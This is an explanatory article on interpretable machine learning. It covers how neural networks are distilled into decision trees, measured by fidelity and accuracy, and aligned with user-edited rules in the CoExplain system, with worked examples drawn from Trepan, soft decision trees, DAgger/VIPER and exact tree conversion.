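# Distilling a neural network into a decision tree and aligning it with user-defined rules

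## What does it mean to distill a network into a tree and align it with rules?

A neural network makes a prediction from the attributes of a case, such as a person's age and working hours, by passing them through layers of weighted sums. A decision tree makes its prediction through a short series of yes-or-no tests. Networks fit many kinds of data well but are hard to read, while a small tree is easy to read. Distilling a network into a tree means fitting a tree to the network's predictions, so that a person can see roughly how the network decides. To align the network with rules, a person states how it should decide, and training pushes its predictions towards agreement with those rules.

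*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two operations in a system called CoExplain. XAI is short for explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models' decisions understandable to people. One of the paper's test tasks is to predict whether a person's income is high or low from five attributes: age, education, marital status, investment gain and weekly working hours. The example here is a simplified version of that task with ten invented people.

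### How a neural network computes and learns

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. With two inputs the formula is

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

A common activation function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the attributes, each layer passes its output to the next, and the last layer gives the prediction. The activation function's nonlinearity matters because a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

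Training sets the weights and biases to reduce a loss function, a number that grows as the predictions move further from the known answers. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation calculates all these rates of change in one backward pass through the layers.

For example, a single neuron might have a weight of 0.8 for education, a weight of 0.4 for hours, and a bias of −0.5. If a person's rescaled education and hours are 1.0 and 0.5, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.62, a 62 percent probability of high income. If the person's income is in fact high, the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for such tasks, is −ln(0.62), or 0.47. The slope of the loss for each weight is the prediction minus the answer, times the input,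 which gives −0.38 for education and −0.19 for hours. With a step size of 0.5, the weights rise to 0.99 and 0.49 and the bias to −0.31. The predicted probability for the same person rises to 0.72, and the loss falls to 0.33. Training repeats this step many times over many cases.

In that single neuron, the weights can still be read as reasons of a sort, since more education pushes the prediction up. This no longer works with several layers, because a weight in the second layer multiplies the output of a neuron that has already mixed all the attributes, and its effect depends on the other neurons' outputs. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, call this a distributed representation, in which a single number means almost nothing without the numbers around it. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with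 their connections, would leave every prediction unchanged. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in their July 2026 review *Symbols and Neurons*, add that networks can rely on correlations that predict well in the data but have no meaning for the people concerned. An explanation of such a network may look plausible and still be wrong about causes.

The networks in CoExplain's user study were tiny by current standards, with about five layers and 150 neurons. Even so, five fully connected layers of 30 neurons would have 3,600 weights between them, and a user who disagreed with the model would have no way to tell which ones to change.

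### How a decision tree decides, and how CART grows one

Here is a tree with two questions for the income task. Its thresholds come from a longer rule in Chen and colleagues' appendix. Education is a number on a scale of levels.

```
education > 13?
├─ yes: weekly hours > 36?
│       ├─ yes: high income
│       └─ no:  low income
└─ no:  low income
```

Each test is a node, and the number in it is the threshold. Each node has two branches, one per answer, and each branch leads to either another test or a leaf, which holds a prediction. The tree's depth is the number of tests on its longest path, which is two here. Its topology is which attributes it tests, in what order, and where the branches end. Changing the threshold from 36 to 40 doesn't change the topology, but testing hours before education does. Each path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule, so this tree is equivalent to three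 rules.

People can write trees by hand, or algorithms can grow them from data. The standard algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees). The table below uses ten invented people to show how it works. The last column holds the predictions of an imaginary network, which we will use later.

| Person | Education | Weekly hours | True income | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 45 | high | high |
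| B | 14 | 40 | high | high |
| C | 15 | 50 | high | high |
| D | 16 | 38 | high | high |
| E | 14 | 34 | low | low |
| F | 9 | 40 | low | low |
| G | 10 | 50 | low | high |
| H | 9 | 30 | low | low |
| I | 12 | 35 | low | low |
| J | 13 | 45 | low | high |

CART tries every attribute and every useful threshold, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. It usually judges splits by Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in a group. This is the chance of mislabelling a random member of the group if its label is drawn at random according to the group's class shares. A group with a single class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5.

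Four of the ten people have high incomes, so the impurity at the start is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Splitting at education above 13 gives one group of five with four high incomes (impurity 0.32) and another of five with none (impurity 0). The average, weighted by group size, is 0.16. Splitting at 36 hours gives a group of seven with four high incomes (0.49) and a group of three with none (0), for an average of 0.34. No other split beats 0.16, so the tree splits on education first. Among the five people with education above 13, the one with a low income works 34 hours and the rest work 38 or more. Splitting at the midpoint, 36, separates them and gives the two-question tree above.

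CART is greedy. It takes the best next split and never revises it, so it can miss a better tree that starts with a weaker split. A footnote in the CoExplain paper mentions information gain as the splitting criterion, which replaces Gini impurity with entropy, −Σpₖ log₂ pₖ. The choice makes no difference here, since education is still the better split, gaining 0.61 bits compared with 0.28 for hours.

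A tree is readable only while it stays small. Stan and colleagues warn that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation comprehensible, because its size, depth and attribute names also matter. A tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves. CoExplain uses a tree pruned to a depth of four, which has at most 16 leaves, whereas a tree of depth ten can have up to 1,024.

A tree can be grown directly from the data, without a network. The common reason for using a network anyway is that readable models tend to be less accurate. Ciatto and colleagues call this the interpretability/performance trade-off and treat it as an empirical regularity. Others, notably the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, regard it as a myth, and their doubt seems reasonable for data with five named attributes. Chen and colleagues have another reason for keeping the network. Gradient descent can adjust a network towards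 several goals at once, including constraints that a user sets, and CART has no comparable mechanism.

### Distillation, fidelity and accuracy

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers of large language models use it to obtain a smaller model that costs less to run. Here the purpose is to obtain a model that a person can read. The network that supplies the outputs is the teacher network, and the tree fitted to them is the distilled tree. In CoExplain, the teacher network M makes a prediction ŷ = M(x) for each case x, and CART grows a tree on the pairs (x, ŷ), without using the true labels at this stage. Other methods grow the distilled tree differently, but all of them fit it to the network's behaviour.

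The imaginary network in the table is wrong about two people, G and J, whose incomes it predicts as high. If CART works from the network's predictions instead of the true incomes, the best first split changes to hours above 36, which leaves an average impurity of 0.17, compared with 0.40 for education above 13. Among the people who work more than 36 hours, a second split at education above 9 separates F from the rest. The distilled tree therefore predicts a high income for anyone who works more than 36 hours and has an education level above 9. The tree makes it easy to see that the network predicts high incomes at much lower education levels than the true incomes justify.

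Two different quantities measure how good a distilled tree is. Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model's prediction matches the true label. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the tree and the network give the same prediction, right or wrong; Chen and colleagues call it faithfulness. The example pulls them apart:

| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary network | 8 of 10 | (not applicable) |
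| Tree grown on true incomes | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Distilled tree | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Of the two trees, the one grown on true incomes predicts income better, but it is a worse explanation of the network because it doesn't show the network's mistakes on G and J.

A tree's fidelity to the network limits how far its accuracy can differ from the network's. In a task with two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If the network is right on 80 percent of cases and the tree agrees with it on 95 percent, the tree's accuracy must lie between 75 and 85 percent. But high fidelity is not evidence that the network is right. In the CoExplain study, the distilled trees matched the network on 97.5 percent of income cases, while the networks that participants could read but not edit averaged 78.9 percent accuracy over three tasks.

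### What "align" means here

Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned when it is wrong or its reasoning conflicts with what the user knows or believes about the subject. Aligning the model means making its decisions agree with rules that the user has stated in a user tree, which is a decision tree that a person has written or edited. Someone who looks at the distilled tree above and thinks an education level of 10 is too low for a high income might change the 9 to a 13. The alignment has worked if the retrained network then predicts low incomes for G and J. One can check the alignment by counting the cases on which the network and the user tree agree, or by comparing the user tree with a newly distilled one. The "bidirectional" alignment in the paper's subtitle also includes the claim that editing the rules improves the user's understanding of the model.

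Aligning an AI system with human values is a much larger task, which concerns what the system aims at, whose values should count, and how the system behaves in situations no one wrote a rule for. A user tree doesn't settle these questions. For example, the income rule in the CoExplain appendix first tests marital status. A network that reproduced the rule perfectly would be aligned in the narrow sense, but a bank that used the rule to grant loans might well be acting unfairly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users can write biased or mistaken rules and that the system may adopt them.

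### The loop, and the research behind it

The procedure is a loop. An engineer trains a teacher network on data and distills it into a tree. A user reads the tree and rewrites any threshold, attribute or entire branch that seems wrong. A parser converts this user tree into a neural network whose weights encode the same rules. Gradient descent retrains that network on the data, with a penalty in the loss for departing from the user's rules. CART then distills the retrained network into a new tree, which the user can accept or edit again. The parser builds its network from the user tree rather than the teacher's weights, so retraining has to relearn from the data anything the teacher had learned that the tree left out.

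Both directions are established lines of research. Going from network to tree is called symbolic knowledge extraction, and going from rules to network is called symbolic knowledge injection, where "symbolic" covers any language that both people and computers can interpret. Ciatto and colleagues treat the two as inverse activities and catalogue 132 methods for extraction and 117 for injection. Injection has older roots, going back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simple threshold neurons can compute the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".

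Joining the halves is not a new idea either. In their 2005 survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Bader and Hitzler described a "neural-symbolic learning cycle" in which expert knowledge enters a network, the network trains on raw data, and the refined knowledge is extracted in symbolic form. They also observed that studies often dealt with only part of the cycle. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, a 2017 survey, lists four steps: translating knowledge into the network, learning from examples, reasoning with the network, and extracting knowledge from it.

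CoExplain completes this cycle by having an ordinary user do the editing. Earlier injection methods mostly required someone who could write formal logic and build it into a training program, whereas CoExplain's users drag attributes into a flowchart and type in thresholds. Its developers also tested it with 43 people. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies in the field and found few experiments with human subjects.

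## How is a tree learned from a trained network?

CoExplain uses the simplest distillation method, running CART on the network's predictions for the cases in the dataset. The main setting is the tree's depth, which Chen and colleagues tuned to get the highest fidelity. Depth has to be tuned on cases that were not used to fit the tree, because a deeper tree will match its training cases at least as well as a shallower one, even if it has only memorised them. While retraining the network, CoExplain repeats the distillation at every batch to check how the tree is changing.

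### A worked example with eight cases

An example task has one attribute, with values from 1 to 8, and two classes, 0 and 1. The network misclassifies only the case with input 3.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network's label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CART fits the network's labels with one split, at 4.5. The distilled tree agrees with the network on all eight cases, so its fidelity is 8/8. Its accuracy is 7/8 because it repeats the network's mistake on input 3.

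On the true labels, the best first split is also at 4.5, with an average impurity of 0.19 compared with 0.21 for a split at 2.5. Everything above 4.5 belongs to class 1, but the four cases below it have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, and CART needs two more splits to separate them:

```
input > 4.5?
├─ yes: 1
└─ no:  input > 2.5?
        ├─ yes: input > 3.5?
        │       ├─ yes: 0
        │       └─ no:  1
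        └─ no:  0
```

This tree has an accuracy of 8/8 and a fidelity of 7/8. Which tree would do better on new cases depends on whether input 3 is labelled correctly. If its label is a recording error, the two extra splits encode that error, and the distilled tree is smaller and more accurate. If the label is right, the distilled tree repeats the network's mistake. A network that has not overfitted tends to smooth over isolated odd cases, which is one reason a distilled tree can predict better than a tree grown directly on the data.

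### Why the lower nodes run short of data

Each split divides a node's cases between two branches, so lower nodes have fewer cases. If the splits are even, 1,000 cases at the top become 125 per node after three splits and about four after eight. A split chosen from four cases mostly reflects chance. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, point out that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the depth.

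Someone growing a tree on true labels can fix this only by collecting more data. A trained network makes this easier because it can label any input, including one nobody has observed. In the example with eight cases, CART put the threshold at 4.5 only because that is halfway between 4 and 5, but the network's boundary could lie anywhere between them. Suppose we run the network on 4.5 and get a 1, then on 4.25 and get another 1, then on 4.125 and get a 0. These three runs place the boundary between 4.125 and 4.25.

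### Trepan: growing a tree by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan in the mid-1990s, an algorithm that builds the whole tree by querying the network. It treats the network as an oracle, which returns a label for any case submitted to it. Trepan doesn't need access to the weights, so it would work equally well on any other opaque model.

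The algorithm first labels the training cases with the network and starts from a single-leaf tree. It then repeats four steps.

1. It picks the leaf to expand. CART's order of growth doesn't matter if the tree grows to its full size, but Trepan has a limit on the number of nodes and has to spend them well. It scores each leaf n by f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. A leaf that receives 40 percent of cases and agrees with the network on 95 percent of them scores 0.02. A leaf that receives 10 percent and agrees on 60 percent scores 0.04, so Trepan expands it first.

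2. It generates new cases for that leaf. Each must satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree, or it would never get there. If the path says "education above 13" and "hours above 36", Trepan draws random values for all the attributes within those limits and has the network label the result. In the experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real and generated together, before each split.

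3. It chooses a test. Trepan finds the best ordinary split and uses it as the seed for an m-of-n test, which is true when at least m of its n conditions hold. "At least two of: education above 13, hours above 36, some investment gain" is a 2-of-3 test. An ordinary tree would need five nodes to express the same rule. The search is greedy: at each step it adds a condition, either keeping m as it was or raising it by one, and keeps the change if the split improves.

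4. It decides whether each new branch should stop there. Trepan queries the network until it is confident that nearly all the cases reaching the branch belong to one class, or until it is clear that they do not. Branches of one class become permanent leaves.

In the second step, Trepan draws each attribute from its own distribution in the training data, without modelling how attributes are related. For the income task, it could therefore generate a 19-year-old with a doctorate. The network will label this person despite having learned nothing about such people, and the tree may waste nodes reproducing unreliable labels for cases that never occur.

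Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four datasets: heart disease, promoters (stretches of DNA where a gene starts being copied), protein-coding regions of DNA, and votes in the US Congress. They capped the trees at 15 tests, the size of a full tree of depth four, the same depth as CoExplain's trees. For comparison, they grew trees on the true labels with C4.5, another standard algorithm.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in Trepan tree |
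|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The distilled trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The m-of-n tests alone can't explain this, because Craven and Shavlik also trained on the true labels an algorithm that uses such tests, and it did worse than Trepan every time. The advantage must come largely from the network, through its smoother labels, the extra cases, or both, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

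The promoter result also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity. The tree was three points less accurate than the network, yet it disagreed with the network on one case in seven. The figures imply that the tree was right in about 40 percent of those disagreements. The tree therefore predicted promoters fairly well, but it predicted the network's outputs less reliably.

The claim that Trepan's trees are readable has weaker support than the claim about their accuracy, because Craven and Shavlik measured the trees' size but not whether anyone understood them. Trepan's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's, but each test could contain several conditions. Counted by conditions, Trepan's heart-disease trees were slightly larger than C4.5's (20.8 compared with 17.5), and its promoter trees were twice as large. Its trees were much smaller only on protein coding (36 compared with 155).

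Later researchers mostly kept the queries and dropped the m-of-n tests. In a survey of methods that combine networks and trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) describe several of these later methods, including one that uses Trepan's sampling and then grows an ordinary CART tree on the sampled points. That version suits a process in which people repeatedly edit the tree, since a user can change a single threshold more easily than a 3-of-5 test. CoExplain's method is even simpler and uses only the cases in the dataset.

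### Soft targets and soft decision trees

All the methods so far use the network's labels and discard its confidence. Suppose the network in the example with eight cases computes σ(x − 4.5). It gives class 1 a probability of 0.03 for input 1 and 0.38 for input 4. Both round to the label 0, although the prediction is nearly certain for input 1 and close to undecided for input 4. Training the student model on the probabilities, which researchers call soft targets, preserves this difference, so each case provides more information.

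Frosst and Hinton used soft targets to train a different kind of tree. In a soft decision tree, a case doesn't go left or right at a node. It goes both ways, with a probability for each. The probability of going right at node i is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where x·wᵢ is a weighted sum of all the attributes and β is a constant that makes the decision sharper as it grows. With β = 1, this is the single neuron from the previous section. Each leaf holds a fixed probability distribution over the classes, which the model learns in training and which then stays the same for every case. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path.

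Suppose a tree has one node and two leaves. The right leaf gives high income a probability of 0.9, and the left leaf gives it 0.2. For a person whose weighted sum plus bias is 0.5, the probability of going right is 0.62. The prediction can be the average of the leaves, 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.63, or the value of the more probable leaf, 0.9. If β were 5, the probability of going right would be 0.92 and the two predictions would be much closer, at 0.85 and 0.9.

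Because every part of this calculation is smooth, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, whereas CART fixes one split at a time. The engineer chooses the depth in advance. The loss for a case is the cross-entropy between each leaf's distribution Q and the target distribution T, weighted by the probability P of reaching that leaf:

L(x) = −Σ_leaves P_leaf(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₖ

(The paper's equation also takes the logarithm of the sum, which would be undefined because the sum is negative. The version here follows the paper's description in words.) If the network gives the person in our example an 80 percent chance of a high income, the cross-entropy is 0.55 at the right leaf and 1.33 at the left one, and the weighted loss is 0.84. Gradient descent can lower this loss by sending similar people to the right more often and adjusting the two leaves.

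In a typical training failure, a node sends almost every case to the same side and gets stuck there because the sigmoid is so flat that the gradient nearly vanishes. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for using the two branches unevenly and halved its strength at each level down the tree, since an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network classified 99.21 percent of the test images correctly. A soft tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45 percent when trained on the true labels, and 96.76 percent when trained on a mixture of those labels and the network's soft predictions. Distillation therefore closed about half of the gap, but the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On a dataset of letters described by numerical attributes, distillation raised the tree's accuracy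 from 78.0 to 81.0 percent. This closed only about a sixth of the gap to the teacher, a group of networks that scored 95.9 percent.

These scores are all accuracies. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, and their purpose was different from CoExplain's. They meant the soft tree to replace the network when making predictions, so that a person could inspect the model making the decision. The tree's agreement with the network matters less in that role.

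A soft tree is harder to read than an ordinary one because each node combines every attribute, while an ordinary node tests one attribute against one number. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a path through eight soft nodes involves more than 6,000 weights. For images, one can display each node's weights as a picture, and Frosst and Hinton show a node near the bottom of a smaller tree that tests for the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. In a table of personal attributes, a soft node would be a formula such as 0.8 × education + 0.4 × hours − 0.5, and a user who thinks the education requirement is too low would have no education threshold to change. Averaging the leaves makes predictions even harder to follow, because all 255 nodes then contribute to each one. Frosst and Hinton found averaging only marginally more accurate and used the most probable leaf instead.

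### Distilling a policy that acts over time

In the income task, a wrong prediction about one person has no effect on who comes next. A network that controls a system is different because it follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state of the system, and each action affects which state follows. In the standard cart-pole task, for instance, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. If a distilled tree makes one bad push, the pole leans further than it ever did under the network's control. The tree has no training cases for that position, so it is likely to make another mistake.

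*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly these errors can compound. Suppose a student policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, and a run lasts T steps. The student has T chances to make a first mistake, which can lead to mistakes in up to T further steps, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that limit is 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would average 0.1.

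Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the student on the states it reaches itself. With a tree as the student, it works as follows:

1. Run the teacher network, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree. For every state it reaches, record the action that the network would have taken there.
3. Add these pairs to the dataset and fit a new tree to everything collected so far.
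4. Repeat the second and third steps, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

After a few rounds, the dataset includes the awkward positions that the tree's mistakes lead to, along with the actions the network would take to recover from them. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. The improvement is large when the network can recover quickly, because u is then small. But if one wrong push drops the pole for good, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

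Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address such critical states with an algorithm called VIPER. Many networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, also estimate the total future reward of each possible action. VIPER weights each state by the gap between its highest and lowest estimates. If the pole is upright, a wrong push might lower the expected reward from 100 to 99, for a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, the reward might drop from 100 to 5, for a weight of 95. VIPER resamples the DAgger dataset in proportion to these weights and runs CART on the result, so the tree's splits are concentrated on states where a mistake would lose the most reward. DAgger's guarantee doesn't fully apply to VIPER, because CART lacks the mathematical properties that the proof requires. Still, Bastani and colleagues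 report that VIPER produced trees that played a version of the video game Pong perfectly and were a tenth of the size of DAgger's.

Those trees could still have several hundred nodes, which is too many for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a computer can check them exhaustively. In a simplified Pong, they used such a check to find a situation in which the tree would lose. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they used it to prove that the tree never loses. VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their level of performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). No sampling scheme can make a tree match a policy that trees approximate badly, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree distilled from such a policy will perform badly.

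Data aggregation has a drawback when the tree is meant to explain the network. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that some of the added states might never occur under the teacher's control, yet they affect the tree's structure. The tree could then contain branches for situations the network never encounters. Their alternative uses only states the teacher visited, and its splitting criterion accounts for how bad each wrong action is. The objection matters if the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, but a tree that will replace the network needs to be trained on the states it will reach.

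DAgger is still used for explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use it to distill an agent's policy into a tree. A language model then describes the path that the current state follows through the tree. Participants who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. Readers never see the tree, so it can be much deeper than one meant for display.

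### Would a second run give the same tree?

Random queries solve the shortage of data, but two runs on the same network use different generated cases and may produce different trees. If education and hours are almost equally good first splits, a slight difference in the sample decides which one ends up at the top. The lower splits then change too, because each lower node receives only the cases that the upper splits send to it. The two trees might have equal fidelity and still lead a reader to different conclusions about which inputs most affect the network's output.

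*Approximation Trees* (2018) tests each split before accepting it. The method checks whether the best split scores far enough above the alternatives that a fresh sample would very probably lead to the same choice. If not, it generates more cases and tests again. When the top splits score almost equally, this can require enormous samples. The paper concludes that many published explanations based on distilled trees may depend as much on the particular sample as on the model.

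*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) replaces the single large sample with many separate ones. At each node, the algorithm draws about 100 fresh samples and finds the best single split for each. It then uses the attribute chosen most often and the most common threshold for that attribute. A node is more stable the more often the same attribute is chosen and the more tightly its thresholds cluster. For example, a node is a trustworthy part of the explanation if education is chosen 97 times out of 100 with thresholds between 12.9 and 13.1, but the choice of attribute is close to random if education is chosen 52 times and hours 48.

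Repeating every split 100 times takes a lot of computation, so Lu and Lee do it only for the few nodes near the top that people will read, and grow the rest of the tree in the ordinary way. They also prove that each split converges to a single choice as the sample grows, provided that one split is strictly the best and the cases are drawn uniformly from the whole range of the attributes. Uniform sampling becomes inefficient as the number of attributes grows, so they recommend it for fewer than 20 continuous attributes.

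In their simulation, eight of the nine readable splits used the same attribute in every repetition, and the ninth did so 97 percent of the time. The test was easy because there were only two attributes to choose from, and the teacher was a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) instead of a neural network. The stability holds only for a fixed teacher. When Lu and Lee distilled two different models of Boston house prices, the three most important attributes were social status, number of rooms and air pollution for one model, and social status, crime and number of rooms for the other. They regard both explanations as valid, which is fair if each tree describes its own model. A reader who wants to understand house prices still has to choose between them.

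CoExplain generates no random cases, so distilling the same network twice from the same data should give the same tree, apart from exact ties between splits. But the network changes during retraining, and a small change in its predictions can alter the tree substantially. In the example with eight cases, if retraining corrected only the network's prediction for input 3, its labels would all match the true ones, and the user would see the distilled tree grow from one split to three.

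## What is lost when the network becomes a tree?

A large class of networks can be converted into trees that make the same prediction as the network on every possible input, so the conversion doesn't have to lose anything. But the exact tree is usually too big, or its tests too complicated, for anyone to read, so the trees people read are approximations. How much they leave out depends on the task, the number of leaves and the kinds of test they may use.

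### How to build an exact tree

Exact methods rely on an activation function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common alternative to the sigmoid. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For any case, every hidden neuron is therefore either on or off. Once we know which ones are on, only multiplication and addition remain, so the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the attributes. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the possible inputs divide into regions and one linear formula gives the output within each region.

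*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) uses this property in EC-DT (exact-convertible decision tree), an algorithm that builds the tree directly from the network's weights, going through the hidden neurons in order.

1. Each neuron in the first layer becomes a test of whether its weighted sum of the attributes is above 0.
2. A neuron in a later layer takes other neurons' outputs as its inputs, and the path so far fixes which of those neurons are on. EC-DT replaces each one that is on with its formula and drops the ones that are off. This leaves a weighted sum of the original attributes to test.
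3. After the last hidden neuron, the path ends in a leaf, which holds the formula for the network's output in that region.
4. EC-DT deletes every path whose tests contradict each other.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network can compute it by adding the outputs of two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The tree for that network is:

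```
x₁ − x₂ > 0?
├─ yes: x₂ − x₁ > 0?
│       ├─ yes: impossible
│       └─ no:  output x₁ − x₂
└─ no:  x₂ − x₁ > 0?
        ├─ yes: output x₂ − x₁
        └─ no:  output 0
```

The two differences can't both be positive, so EC-DT deletes the first path. The other three paths give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) produces an exact list of if-then rules instead of a tree. The method needs attributes with a limited number of values, so numbers such as age must first be sorted into ranges. For each neuron in the first layer, the algorithm finds the combinations of values that switch it on. It then combines these conditions layer by layer until it has rules for the final prediction. In the paper's example, a network with two hidden neurons and a dozen weights predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. The network is equivalent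 to two rules: a red, medium tomato is ripe, and so is a red, big one. All other tomatoes are unripe.

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the neurons' activations for each input, turn each trace into a decision path, and merge the paths into a tree with a section for each hidden layer. They point out that such a tree describes the network at one moment in its training, because further training changes the weights. In a loop like CoExplain's, an exact tree would have to be rebuilt after every round.

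EC-DT could not convert the networks that CoExplain's parser builds, because their first layer uses sigmoids. A sigmoid never switches fully on or off, and the boundaries between the network's predictions can curve.

### Why the exact tree is hard to read

A network with n hidden ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, each a potential leaf of the tree. With 150 neurons, about as many as the networks in CoExplain's study had, there are roughly 10⁴⁵ potential leaves. Most of these patterns are impossible, like the first path in the exclusive-or tree. Suppose there are five attributes and the first layer has 30 neurons, which have more than a billion patterns. Each neuron divides the five-dimensional input space with a flat boundary, and 30 such boundaries can create at most 174,437 regions. That is still far too many leaves to read, and the later layers divide the regions further.

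Exact trees for very small networks can have few rules. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks with ten hidden neurons, which have 1,024 possible activation patterns. The exact trees averaged 13 rules for an artificial task with two attributes and 46 for a banknote dataset. But each rule can contain ten tests, and each test can involve every attribute. With 150 neurons and five attributes, a single path could contain 150 tests and 750 weights, which would be hardly easier to understand than the network's own weights.

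A test such as "education > 13" is readable because it involves only one attribute, but a tree made of such tests can't exactly reproduce a slanted boundary. Suppose education and weekly hours are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a network predicts a high income whenever they add up to more than 1. On a plot of the two attributes, the network's boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase. Three levels of tests on education can cut the plot into eight equal strips, and one test on hours in each strip completes the tree. The finished tree has a depth of four and 16 leaves, the largest size that CoExplain allows.

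In each strip, the tree and the network disagree in two small triangles between the step and the diagonal. Across all the strips, these triangles cover 1/32 of the plot's area, so the tree's fidelity is 96.9 percent if people are spread evenly over the plot. Doubling the leaves to 32 halves the disagreement to 1.6 percent, but no finite number of steps removes it. A tree that could test the sum of education and hours would need only one split to match the network.

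Nguyen and colleagues' results show both sides of this trade-off. In their artificial task, the true boundary was an arc. C5, a successor to C4.5 that tests one attribute at a time, needed an average of 39 rules to reach 97.5 percent fidelity, while the exact tree needed 13. On the banknotes, C5 reached 98.9 percent fidelity with 12 rules, about a quarter as many as the exact tree. The C5 tree disagreed with the network on about one percent of predictions, but it was shorter and much easier to read.

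Lal and Mithal's rules test one attribute at a time and are still exact, since each attribute has only a few values. The drawback is the number of rules. For a version of the income task with nine attributes, a network with nine hidden neurons produced 12,802 rules for high income. The training data contained only 1,793 different combinations of attribute values with a high income, so a list with one rule for each combination would have been about a seventh as long. Networks of the same size produced 280 rules for nursery admissions and 182 for judging cars, so the size of the network doesn't determine the number of rules. Some of the rules are also avoidable, because the algorithm considers the attributes in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several narrower ones.

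### A function that no small tree can copy

A small network can compute the parity of ten bits, but any tree with ordinary tests that computes it is large. The parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd.

Changing any single bit changes the answer. If a path leaves a bit untested, the inputs that reach its leaf form pairs that differ only in that bit and so have opposite answers. The leaf's prediction is therefore right for exactly half of them. A tree of depth nine, which can have up to 512 leaves, leaves at least one bit untested on every path, so it agrees with the network on exactly half of all inputs. An exact tree has to test all ten bits on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

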